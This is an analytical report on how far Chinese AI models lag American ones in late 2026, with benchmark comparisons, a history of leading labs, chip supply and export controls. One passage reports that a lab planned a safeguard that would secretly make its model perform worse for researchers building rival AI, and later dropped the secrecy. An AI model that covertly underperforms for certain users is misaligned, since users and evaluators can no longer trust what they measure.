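CAISI is part of a government that openly wants American AI to win. When CAISI published its first study of DeepSeek in September 2025, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from its parent agency NIST, quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates". The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that the V4 Pro evaluation may also have had a political agenda, noting that CAISI's chart shows China falling further behind while the Artificial Analysis index shows a roughly constant gap.

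CAISI's independence is also in some doubt. In an August letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), Representative Ro Khanna wrote that the administration had ousted one CAISI leader after four days and that another had resigned after three months. He also cited press reports that officials had blocked CAISI from publishing some assessments. If those reports are right, the published results may be only a selection of CAISI's findings, even though it chose its benchmarks for V4 Pro in advance.

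CAISI took steps to treat the Chinese models fairly. It ran V4 Pro on its own servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check for mistakes. It tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics using a prompt from Z.ai, without which the scores would have been 5 to 10 percent lower.

Epoch AI, which has no such official role, reached almost the same result for V4 Pro, and this is the best reply to the charge of bias. V4 Pro's ECI score is just below GPT-5's, which gives a lag of 8.5 months under the simplest matching rule. But Epoch AI's scores also suggest that V4 Pro may not be China's best model. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot had released four days earlier, scored 151.0 and was only five months behind by the same rule. The two models' error ranges overlap, so CAISI may still have picked the right one, but the small difference between their scores changes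 China's estimated lag by more than three months. Eight months is a sound estimate for V4 Pro but probably too long for China as a whole.

The claim that the gap is widening is weaker. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found the gap narrowing, with leading open models four to seven months behind in mid-2026, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. CAISI's own estimate for GLM-5.2 does not suggest widening either.

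Another objection is that CAISI compared V4 Pro's cost with that of only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini. It had excluded American models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, the small unit of text by which labs bill customers. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven tests, with results ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. The comparison therefore leaves out the expensive American models that a company would save the most by replacing with DeepSeek's.

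CAISI defends the comparison by saying it wanted models of similar ability, and the two had similar overall scores, 800 and 749. This is a good way to find the cheapest model at a given level of ability, but it doesn't show what a company would save, or lose in quality, by giving up GPT-5.5. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that CAISI always favours American models. In 2025 CAISI had reported that an American model cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best at a similar level of performance.

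### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and for a few days it seemed China might have caught up. K3 was the largest open-weight model yet, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored it within three points of Claude Fable 5 at about a third of the cost per task. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12.

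scaling01 calculated the backward lag on two indexes. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 fell between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which had come out 49 and 37 days earlier, so the lag was 1.2 to 1.6 months. A comparison with the American trend line gave 2.9 months. On a preliminary ECI score of 155.5, K3 fell between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro. That gave a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months, or 6.1 months from the trend lines.

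Epoch AI later scored K3 somewhat higher, at 157.3. The new score is still between those of the same two American models, so the estimated lag remains 4.4 to 5.3 months. The 90 percent interval around the score corresponds to about two months of lag in either direction.

The two indexes disagree mainly because they contain different tests. Coding problems and agent tasks make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index by scaling01's count, and K3 is very good at both. The ECI includes harder mathematics, and on FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, K3 was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. scaling01 regards the Artificial Analysis index as a measure of everyday usefulness and the ECI as a measure of general ability. That seems about right, so an office choosing a coding assistant and a government estimating China's research capacity could reasonably use different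 numbers.

The forward lag was longer. April's Claude Mythos Preview had an estimated ECI of 161, and scaling01 projected that Chinese models would reach that level in March 2027, 11 months after the model's release. Moonshot's own trend line would reach it in late December 2026, 8.6 months after the release. About three of those months had already passed when K3 came out.

Longer forecasts are much less reliable. scaling01's trend lines cross in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index and never cross on the ECI. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a third set of figures, from Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser. Using METR's data on the length of task that a model can complete half the time, Mozilla found open models about 4.4 months behind. That length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for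 closed ones. If both rates held, open models would catch up in roughly a year. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief has called the report partly advocacy. But there is more reason to doubt the three forecasts because they contradict each other, and all of them extend a short run of data.

### Private tests, different tasks and release dates

Chinese models tend to look closer to the frontier on tests that anyone can download. A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks found open models four to six months behind closed ones on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. It made about 110 measurements of the time between a closed model first crossing a score threshold and an open model crossing the same one, with thresholds usually set every 5 percentage points.

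The most likely reasons are contamination and deliberate practice on the public tests. If so, the figure from private tests is a better guide to how the models handle unfamiliar work, though it may be somewhat too high. To keep questions from the developer, people who run private tests often have outside companies host open models, and faulty hosting can lower the scores. Some "private" tests have also partly leaked, mainly to American labs, which would make closed models look better.

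The private-test result fits some users' experience. Cloutier and colleagues found that K3 beat Fable 5 on their own set of benchmarks, but they preferred Fable for daily work, which they credit partly to Anthropic's software around the model. thezvi thought K3's benchmark results overstated its ability, in part because Moonshot ran every test at maximum effort. He guessed that K3 was at least four months behind, with a median estimate of six.

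The gap depends at least as much on the kind of task as on whether the test is secret. K3 immediately took first place on Arena's coding leaderboard but came tenth on the Vals Index, which tests practical agent work, according to findings by the research firm RedMonk reported in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it was much further behind at cyberattacks.

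An earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, had a similar profile. When CAISI evaluated it in November 2025, the model beat GPT-5 on one of two mathematics tests. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software faults, it solved 56 percent of the problems, while Claude Opus 4, by then more than five months old, solved 67 percent. A single figure for the overall lag does not show differences this large between tasks.

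Most estimates make the lag look shorter than it usually is because they measure it on the day a Chinese model comes out. The lag then grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model arrives. K3 was 4.4 months behind on the ECI at its July launch, counting from the first American model to pass its level. By September 1 it was 5.9 months behind, though its score had not changed. Epoch AI's daily averages avoid this problem.

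The other distortion is that labs finish models well before they release them. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview by February 24, 2026, and the public got the related Fable 5 on June 9. Such delays distort the lag only if they differ between the two countries. If American labs hold models back two months longer than Chinese labs do, a six-month lag between releases means an eight-month lag between finished models. scaling01 guesses that more thorough American safety testing adds about a month. Cloutier and colleagues reply that such delays are not new, since GPT-4 was finished 218 days before its release. Delays may hide part of the American lead, but they can't easily explain why open models now seem to catch up faster.

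### The gap at the end of 2026

In September 2026 The New York Times put the American lead at about six months, close to K3's lag on the ECI at the time. Moonshot then released Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the lag fell again.

The most recent measurement comes from Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), which HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* summarises in Japanese. Raschka scores open models from May 2024 onwards on one fixed version of an Artificial Analysis index. For each one, he measures the time between the release of the earliest closed model that scored at least as high and the release of the open model's weights. Most open models were two to six months behind. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95.

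Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 with a lag of only 64 days, counted to the release of its weights. Moonshot had first offered the model twelve days earlier, on October 23, and counted to that date the lag would be 52 days. By December 3 no open model had overtaken K3.1 Pro, and its lag had grown to 93 days.

Three months is probably too low an estimate of the lag in general ability. K3 was about three months behind at release on Raschka's index and more than four on the ECI. If the two indexes differ by a similar amount for K3.1 Pro, it was roughly four or five months behind in early December, and further behind on private tests.

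The backward lag also doesn't reflect the leader's later progress. By December 3, Claude Fable 5.2 had raised the best score on Raschka's index to 368, against 337 for K3.1 Pro. K3.1 Pro's backward lag stayed the same because Fable 5.1 had already passed 337 in September, but the next Chinese model will have to reach a higher score to match the leader.

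## Which company has the strongest models

As of early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI share first place, and Google is third. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and two days later Epoch AI reported in its newsletter that the model had scored a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had shared the previous record of 169. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, and Epoch AI reported the same day that it had roughly tied Fable 5.2.

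Tests of office work also put the two companies close together. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra roughly tied for the lead in October. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested their successors in November and found that neither met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

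Other tests separate the two companies, but not always in the same order. Fable 5.2 took first place on the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points, passing Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance, where the research firm SemiAnalysis expects the best models to be most valuable. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, the firm's Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) still call GPT-6.2 Astra bad at software engineering, and Fable 5.2 smart but expensive.

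OpenAI was already weaker in software in September, when GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall ECI. Lee split the index by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* and found that Astra had set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable by 164 to 167 in software. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* compared the two models on nine benchmarks, and Astra won five and Fable won four.

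The blogger thezvi argues in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Fable 5.2 is not noticeably better than the cheaper Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and recommends Fable 5.2 for long, difficult or very complex tasks.

### Google, xAI, Meta and the Chinese labs

Epoch AI's scores as of September 1, 2026, allow a comparison of eight companies with error ranges:

| Company | Best model | Released in 2026 | ECI | 90% range |
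|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | June 9 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | April 23 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | July 16 | 157.3 | 154.7–159.7 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 13 | 157.1 | 155.2–159.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | August 2 | 156.4 | 154.6–158.3 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | August 12 | 156.2 | 154.5–158.3 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | August 13 | 155.2 | 153.5–157.2 |
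| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | August 5 | 155.2 | 153.4–157.8 |

The bottom six are within about 2 points of one another and their ranges all overlap, so their order means little. Three of the six are Chinese. The best models from Google, xAI and Meta were no better than Moonshot's, so the American lead over China rested on two companies at that point. Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.2 were each about six months behind the leading models, counting from February, when GPT-5.3 Codex became the first model to score higher than either. Europe was much further behind. Mistral Medium 3.5, released in April, scored 142.5, about the level OpenAI had reached 16 months earlier.

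Google's position changed greatly within two months. Its August model belonged to the Flash line, which Google built to be light and cheap, so its score probably understated what the company could do. Mantell and Stewart report that Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released to the public on October 13, scored 166, equal to Fable 5.1 and 3 points behind the leaders. Recent top models have had margins of error of about 3 points each, so that gap could be due to chance.

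Google later added three more models, Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, between November 10 and 18, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Anthropic's own table shows Carbon ahead of Fable 5.2 on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, by 53.9 percent to 51.4. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Carbon scored 61.2 percent on FrontierSWE v2, a programming test, and Fable 69.9. Kan and colleagues consider Neon an impressive improvement but overrated. Third place seems right for Google, though a customer who mainly wants to automate office routines might rank it first.

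The ranking below Google is less certain. Moonshot has the best claim to fourth place, because Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1 on Raschka's index in the autumn. Meta did better on the Artificial Analysis index than on the ECI. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* lists Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 48 points in September, one more than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and five fewer than the leaders.

### Who has held the top score since GPT-4

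Epoch AI publishes two lists of record-setting models, one for reasoning systems and one for earlier kinds. Merging them shows when first place passed from one company to another. The table uses the same September 1 scores, except in the last four rows, which rely on Epoch AI's later reports.

| Company in front | Models that set records | From | Length of lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | March 14, 2023 | 352 days |
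| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | February 29, 2024 | 40 days |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o | April 9, 2024 | 72 days |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 20, 2024 | 84 days |
| OpenAI | o1-mini, o1 | September 12, 2024 | 200 days |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 31, 2025 | 16 days |
| OpenAI | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro | April 16, 2025 | 216 days |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | November 18, 2025 | 23 days |
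| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro | December 11, 2025 | 180 days |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | June 9, 2026 | About 12 weeks |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Early September 2026 | About 2 months, the last weeks level with Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | November 9, 2026 | 8 days |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 | November 17, 2026 | 18 days by December 5 |

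OpenAI had the top score on 1,020 of the 1,183 days from GPT-4's release to Fable 5's, or 86 percent of the time, although first place changed hands eleven times before the current tie. Google led twice, for 39 days in total. xAI, Meta and the Chinese labs never led, but xAI's Grok 4 came within a point of the record in July 2025.

OpenAI's dominance ended in June 2026. ProPakistani reported that Fable 5 gave Anthropic a one-point lead on the index, its first since Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Since then, the two companies have traded the lead or tied.

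Some of the dates could change because Epoch AI revises its scores as new test results arrive. In an earlier edition of the data, Gemini 3 Pro had 154.0 points and GPT-5.2, including its Pro version, had 152.0. By those scores, OpenAI did not retake the lead on December 11, and Google's second period in the lead lasted longer than 23 days. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 166 to 169 between September and late October, a revision larger than several of the leads in the table.

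OpenAI's record also benefits from its Pro models, which use more computing power on each answer and cost customers more. The standard GPT-5.2 scored 153.3, only a quarter of a point above Gemini 3 Pro, while GPT-5.2 Pro was 2 points ahead. OpenAI's leads would be smaller if companies were ranked by the model that most customers use.

### Whether any company led for long enough

A clear leader has to be ahead by more than the measurement error, and most of the leads in the table are smaller than that. Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 by 0.3 points when each score was uncertain by several points. Fable 5 overtook GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points.

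If the errors in different models' scores are independent, three OpenAI leads since 2024 were too large to be chance:

- From December 17, 2024, o1 was clearly ahead of other companies' models for 69 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet came within a point of it.
- GPT-5 was about 3 points ahead of its nearest rivals, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for 103 days from August 7, 2025.
- GPT-5.4 Pro and then GPT-5.5 Pro were clearly ahead for nearly all of the 96 days from March 5, 2026, apart from a week in April after Claude Opus 4.7 came out.

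GPT-4's lead in 2023 was probably the most substantial. The nearest rival in the data, Anthropic's Claude Instant, was 5 points behind when the record was rising by only about 6 points a year. The ranges for that period are so wide that the data can't quite rule out chance, but few people who used both models would have doubted that GPT-4 was stronger.

The record since 2024 therefore supports clear leads of two to three and a half months. That is long enough to matter in espionage but too short to reshape an economy. It may also do little to keep customers if, as Furman argues, they can switch easily.

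Treating each interruption as the end of a lead may understate OpenAI's position. A customer who stayed with OpenAI from September 2024 to June 2026 had access to the top-scoring model on 94 percent of days, and Google's brief leads would have been a poor reason to switch. OpenAI was arguably the clear leader in general ability for most of that time. The case is weaker for software, where Claude models have tended to do better than their overall scores would predict.

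No company can claim to have the strongest models in December 2026. Fable 5.2 led GPT-6 Astra by 5 points for eight days. That lead was probably real, since margins of error of 3 points on each score would give a margin of about 4 points on the difference.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

Public rankings compare products, and a lab's best product may be much weaker than its best model. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview 105 days before the public got the related Fable 5. Staff access began on February 24, 2026, and the company gave a limited group of outsiders access on April 7.

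scaling01 estimated Mythos Preview's ECI at 161. The best public model on February 24 was OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, at 156.2. If the version Anthropic's staff were using was already about as good as the one released in April, Anthropic was roughly 5 points ahead of any public model, or about four months of progress at the recent rate. OpenAI nevertheless led public rankings throughout the spring, and one of its three clear leads falls in those months.

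Anthropic may not have been ahead, however. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.7, on April 23, but must have finished it some time earlier. If it did so by late February, the two companies' best models, including unreleased ones, were about equally strong at that point. Outsiders can't tell which company was ahead then, or on any other date in the table of leaders. A ranking that included unreleased models may matter more than the public one if labs use their best models to help build the next ones.

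Google also staggers its releases. Partners got Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, two weeks before the public. Until the public release, the strongest Google model the public could buy scored about 9 points lower.

Because of safety restrictions, testers may also not be measuring the model they think they are. When Anthropic's software flags a request to Fable 5 as dangerous, it refuses the request or passes it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that testers had to choose between measuring Fable 5 alone and measuring what a customer would get, including refusals and substitutions. When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5, Opus 4.8 answered about 8 percent of the tasks. Independent testers could not evaluate the less restricted Mythos 5 because Anthropic did not release it publicly.

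Anthropic had also planned a safeguard that would have secretly made Fable 5 perform worse for researchers using it to develop competing AI. *DiffusionGemma breaks 1,000 tokens/second* reports that the company dropped the secrecy after criticism. If the company had kept the safeguard secret, some outside researchers could have underrated the model without knowing why.

Governments can also remove a leader from the market. On June 12, three days after Fable 5's release, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare. The dispute was over a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic called the flaw minor and argued that applying the same standard to everyone would effectively halt new releases, but it cut off all users until July 1. For those 19 days, no customer could use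 the top model on the ECI, and the best model on sale was OpenAI's.

By November, it had become normal for AI companies to restrict some models to approved customers, so a bank's security team could choose from models unavailable to the public. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic offers it only to organisations it has vetted. OpenAI limits GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. PYMNTS reports that GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in the Firefox browser during testing.

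### Users, revenue and market value

Commercial measures can put the companies in another order, since each depends on much besides the quality of the models.

The number of users mostly reflects how a product reaches people. Mark Zuckerberg said in May 2025 that Meta's assistant had a billion monthly users, but Meta's best model at the time, Llama 4 Maverick, scored 133 on the ECI, 14 points below OpenAI's o3. Meta could put its assistant in front of everyone who opened WhatsApp, Instagram or Facebook, so the figure is weak evidence that people would have sought it out. Companies also count users differently. OpenAI's claim of 800 million ChatGPT users that October was a weekly figure, which is a stricter measure than a monthly one.

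Subscription prices also affect the count. In September 2026, OpenAI included GPT-6 Astra in its $20-a-month plan, while Anthropic kept Fable 5.1 for customers paying at least $100, according to Journal du Net. Any difference between the two models' audiences would have partly reflected those prices. Anthropic has since put Fable 5.2 on all its paid plans.

A company's share of business customers is better evidence of quality, because firms can test several models on their own work before they pay. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40 percent of what businesses spent on language models, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent. Yet OpenAI led the ECI for most of that year. Anthropic's strength in software may explain much of the difference, since coding was the largest business use. The estimate is a year old, though, and Menlo is a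 major investor in Anthropic.

Companies also buy the cheapest model that is good enough. Meta's Muse Ember, built for repetitive tasks, costs $0.10 per million input tokens, compared with $8 for Fable 5.2. If many companies used Muse Ember for routine work and Fable for a few hard problems, Meta could get most of the usage with a much weaker model.

Revenue depends on the number of customers and what each one pays, so it can move in the opposite direction from capability. Anthropic charged 20 percent less per token for Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1, so a customer with the same workload would pay less for a better model. Fortune reported in December 2026, within weeks of GPT-6.2 Astra's tie for first place, that OpenAI's revenue growth was said to be stagnating. High revenue does pay for the chips and researchers that produce later models, so it may be a better guide to a company's prospects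 than to its present rank.

Market value is an even less direct measure of model strength. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each in its stock market debut on November 19, raising about $81 billion, the most of any initial public offering. The Associated Press reported that the shares closed 17 percent higher that day, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion. Investors had expected the debut to lift the wider market, but Wall Street had one of its worst weeks in recent times, according to NPR's *Democrats win House by largest margin in 50 years* (2026).

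Anthropic's shares fell below $83 within a week and were about 45 percent above that price by December 4. The company's value rose from under $1.5 trillion to nearly $2.2 trillion in about two weeks, while Fable 5.2 remained its best public model. Investors were revising their guesses about future profits, which depend on competition, regulation and the cost of chips as well as on the models. Comparing Anthropic's value with Google's or Meta's is even harder, because those two companies are mostly advertising businesses.

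## Who has the chips, power, money and researchers

The leading American labs have roughly 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, according to an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, cited in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. Yet the best American models are only months ahead. One reason is that each step in capability takes several times as much compute as the step before. Another is that training methods improve so quickly that a lab that is behind soon needs far fewer chips to reach any given level.

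### How compute becomes capability

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a lab's chips perform to train a model. Efficiency is how much capability the lab gets from each operation, and it rises when researchers find better training methods, model designs or data. Multiplying the two gives effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency

Doubling a lab's training efficiency helps it as much as doubling its training compute. Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency rises about sixfold a year, so a model that needed 6,000 chips last year would need about 1,000 of the same chips this year.

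Suppose a leader has ten times a follower's compute and their methods are equally good. The follower must raise its effective compute tenfold to reach the leader's present level. If its compute stays fixed and efficiency rises sixfold a year for everyone, the time in years, *t*, satisfies 6^t = 10. Therefore

t = ln 10 / ln 6 = 1.29 years, or about 15 months

If the follower's compute also triples each year, its effective compute grows 18-fold a year and the wait falls to ln 10 / ln 18 years, or about 10 months. This wait is the forward lag, so the leader's growth doesn't affect it. If the leader's effective compute also grows 18-fold a year, the backward lag is about 10 months too.

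The result depends heavily on the growth rates. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* (2025) cites an older estimate that efficiency rose only about threefold a year.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in follower's compute | Wait with a tenfold gap | Wait with a 16-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6× | None | 15 months | 19 months |
| 6× | 3× | 10 months | 12 months |
| 3× | None | 25 months | 30 months |
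| 3× | 3× | 13 months | 15 months |

Tripling is a reasonable guess for a lab raising money quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* finds that the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year worldwide since 2024.

IFP did a similar calculation from past trends and concluded that a 16-fold advantage in compute should give the United States a lead of about 13 months. The measured lag averaged seven months from 2023 to 2025. If effective compute grows 18-fold a year, a seven-month lag corresponds to a 5.4-fold gap, so Chinese labs seem to make up the remaining factor of about three in some other way. IFP thinks distillation, or training on the outputs of American models, recovers about half of the 13 months.

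The example's assumptions may explain some of the rest. It assumes that capability depends only on effective compute, that growth is steady, that new methods reach every lab at once, and that both labs give their best model the same share of their chips. The last assumption is probably wrong for China. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) points out that a country short of chips can still give enough of them to a few high-priority projects. The shortage limits how many labs can compete at the frontier, how many models they can train at once and how many customers they can serve.

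By the same formula, if growth is 18-fold a year, doubling the leader's compute adds about three months to its lead (ln 2 / ln 18 of a year).

### Where the chips are

Analysts measure computing power in H100-equivalents, named after the H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia began shipping in 2022. A chip that does arithmetic twice as fast as an H100 counts as two.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs and production records that 72 percent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself. China received 18 percent of the chips, but they were weaker on average. The American share rose from 60 to 63 percent a year between 2022 and 2024 to 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that reproduces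 Epoch AI's data.

Ownership of AI compute is even more concentrated than its location. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

China's total is much less certain. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated it at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled chips and chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. A separate calculation, based on how much compute Chinese models would need, gave nearly the same figure, but ChinaTalk is confident only that the true number is within a factor of ten. The Institute for Progress has since put the total at 4.6 million and projected 8.8 million for 2027, with American designs making up about 65 percent. That projection predates the US government's November restrictions on chip rentals abroad.

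### Huawei against Nvidia

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is behind Nvidia in quality and volume. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic per second as Nvidia's four-year-old H100. Nvidia's B300 does nearly seven times as much as the Ascend, and Epoch AI expects the gap between the two companies' best chips to reach about 17.5 times in 2027.

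By the same estimate, Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Adjusted for quality, Huawei's output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, cites a lower estimate from IFP that Huawei will produce only 1 to 2 percent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States this year.

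Huawei compares better with Nvidia when price is included. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the best version of Huawei's Ascend 950 and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, Nvidia's chip provides 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar but the same memory bandwidth, which is the speed at which data moves between a chip and its memory. Bandwidth often limits how fast a model can write an answer, so Huawei's chips may be more competitive for serving customers than for training.

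The immediate bottleneck for Huawei's Ascend chips is high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips. Chinese factories can supply enough for only about 240,000 of this year's 1.5 million Ascends. The rest use slower memory, smuggled parts or a stockpile of foreign memory that Epoch AI expects to run out this year. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much in 2028, its output would reach only 11 percent of Nvidia's.

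Huawei's Ascend chips have other weaknesses that more memory would not fix. American rules keep the most advanced chip-printing machines out of China, so SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's. Huawei's software is also immature. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei engineers came to help but could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

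Huawei tries to compensate by connecting more chips. It plans to ship a system this year that links up to 8,192 of them, while Nvidia's standard unit links 72. Distant chips in the larger system share connections, and Huawei has not published figures showing how much this slows them down. In Epoch AI's most optimistic scenario, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, still less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Forecasts that far ahead could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but that would not close the gap.

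### Export controls and the ways around them

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In December 2025 President Trump loosened them by letting Nvidia sell the H200, now two generations old, to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026, his administration had approved shipping nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*.

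Many of those chips never arrived, because Beijing also restricts H200 imports to make Chinese companies buy domestic chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reports that around 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of chips from the H200's generation in the quarter to October 25. On November 17 the company said it had stopped shipping them but gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

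Chinese firms also get American chips without Washington's approval. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute, though the figure could be as low as 290,000 or as high as 1.6 million.

Renting chips was easier and generally legal. A Chinese lab could train models on Nvidia chips in Malaysia without importing any. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that chips rented abroad provide a fifth of China's compute and a third of its compute suitable for training the most advanced models.

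On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department moved to close this route by requiring suppliers to get a licence before sending chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* quotes Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, as saying that the rule "sets everyone back in China". Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cites a Reuters report that Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had already delayed releases because it had lost access to chips.

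The rule's effect will depend on enforcement. ChinaTalk calculates that every 10 percentage points of China's rented compute that the rule blocks will put the country's supply of frontier compute a little over a month further behind by the end of 2028. Blocking half would set China's compute back by five or six months, and its AI capabilities probably by less. The rule exempts data centres that only run recommendation systems, such as the software that chooses videos for TikTok's users. That could become a large loophole, since ByteDance, TikTok's owner, is probably the main customer of the company behind the two largest Malaysian sites. The rule also doesn't yet cover Chinese firms that rent chips inside the United States.

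### Investment

Stanford's AI Index counted $285.9 billion of private AI investment in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to one. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) notes that these figures leave out Chinese government funds, which complicates the comparison. One state-led fund for AI start-ups has $8.2 billion, according to RAND's *China's Evolving Industrial Policy for AI* (2025). Even if that fund had spent everything in 2025, the ratio would have been 14 to one. China has other public funds, but they would have needed to supply more than $250 billion to close the gap.

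Capital spending is a better guide than private investment to who can train and run models, because the largest companies pay for data centres out of their own revenue. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle would spend about $764 billion in 2026, compared with $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. That ratio of 7.5 to one is a third of the ratio for private investment.

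The Chinese labs also earn much less from their models. Epoch AI estimates that the six leading Chinese AI firms earn about 10 percent as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Chan told Congress that both a lack of capital and export controls limit the compute available to Chinese start-ups. Cheaper chips would therefore help them even if Washington lifted every restriction.

### Electricity

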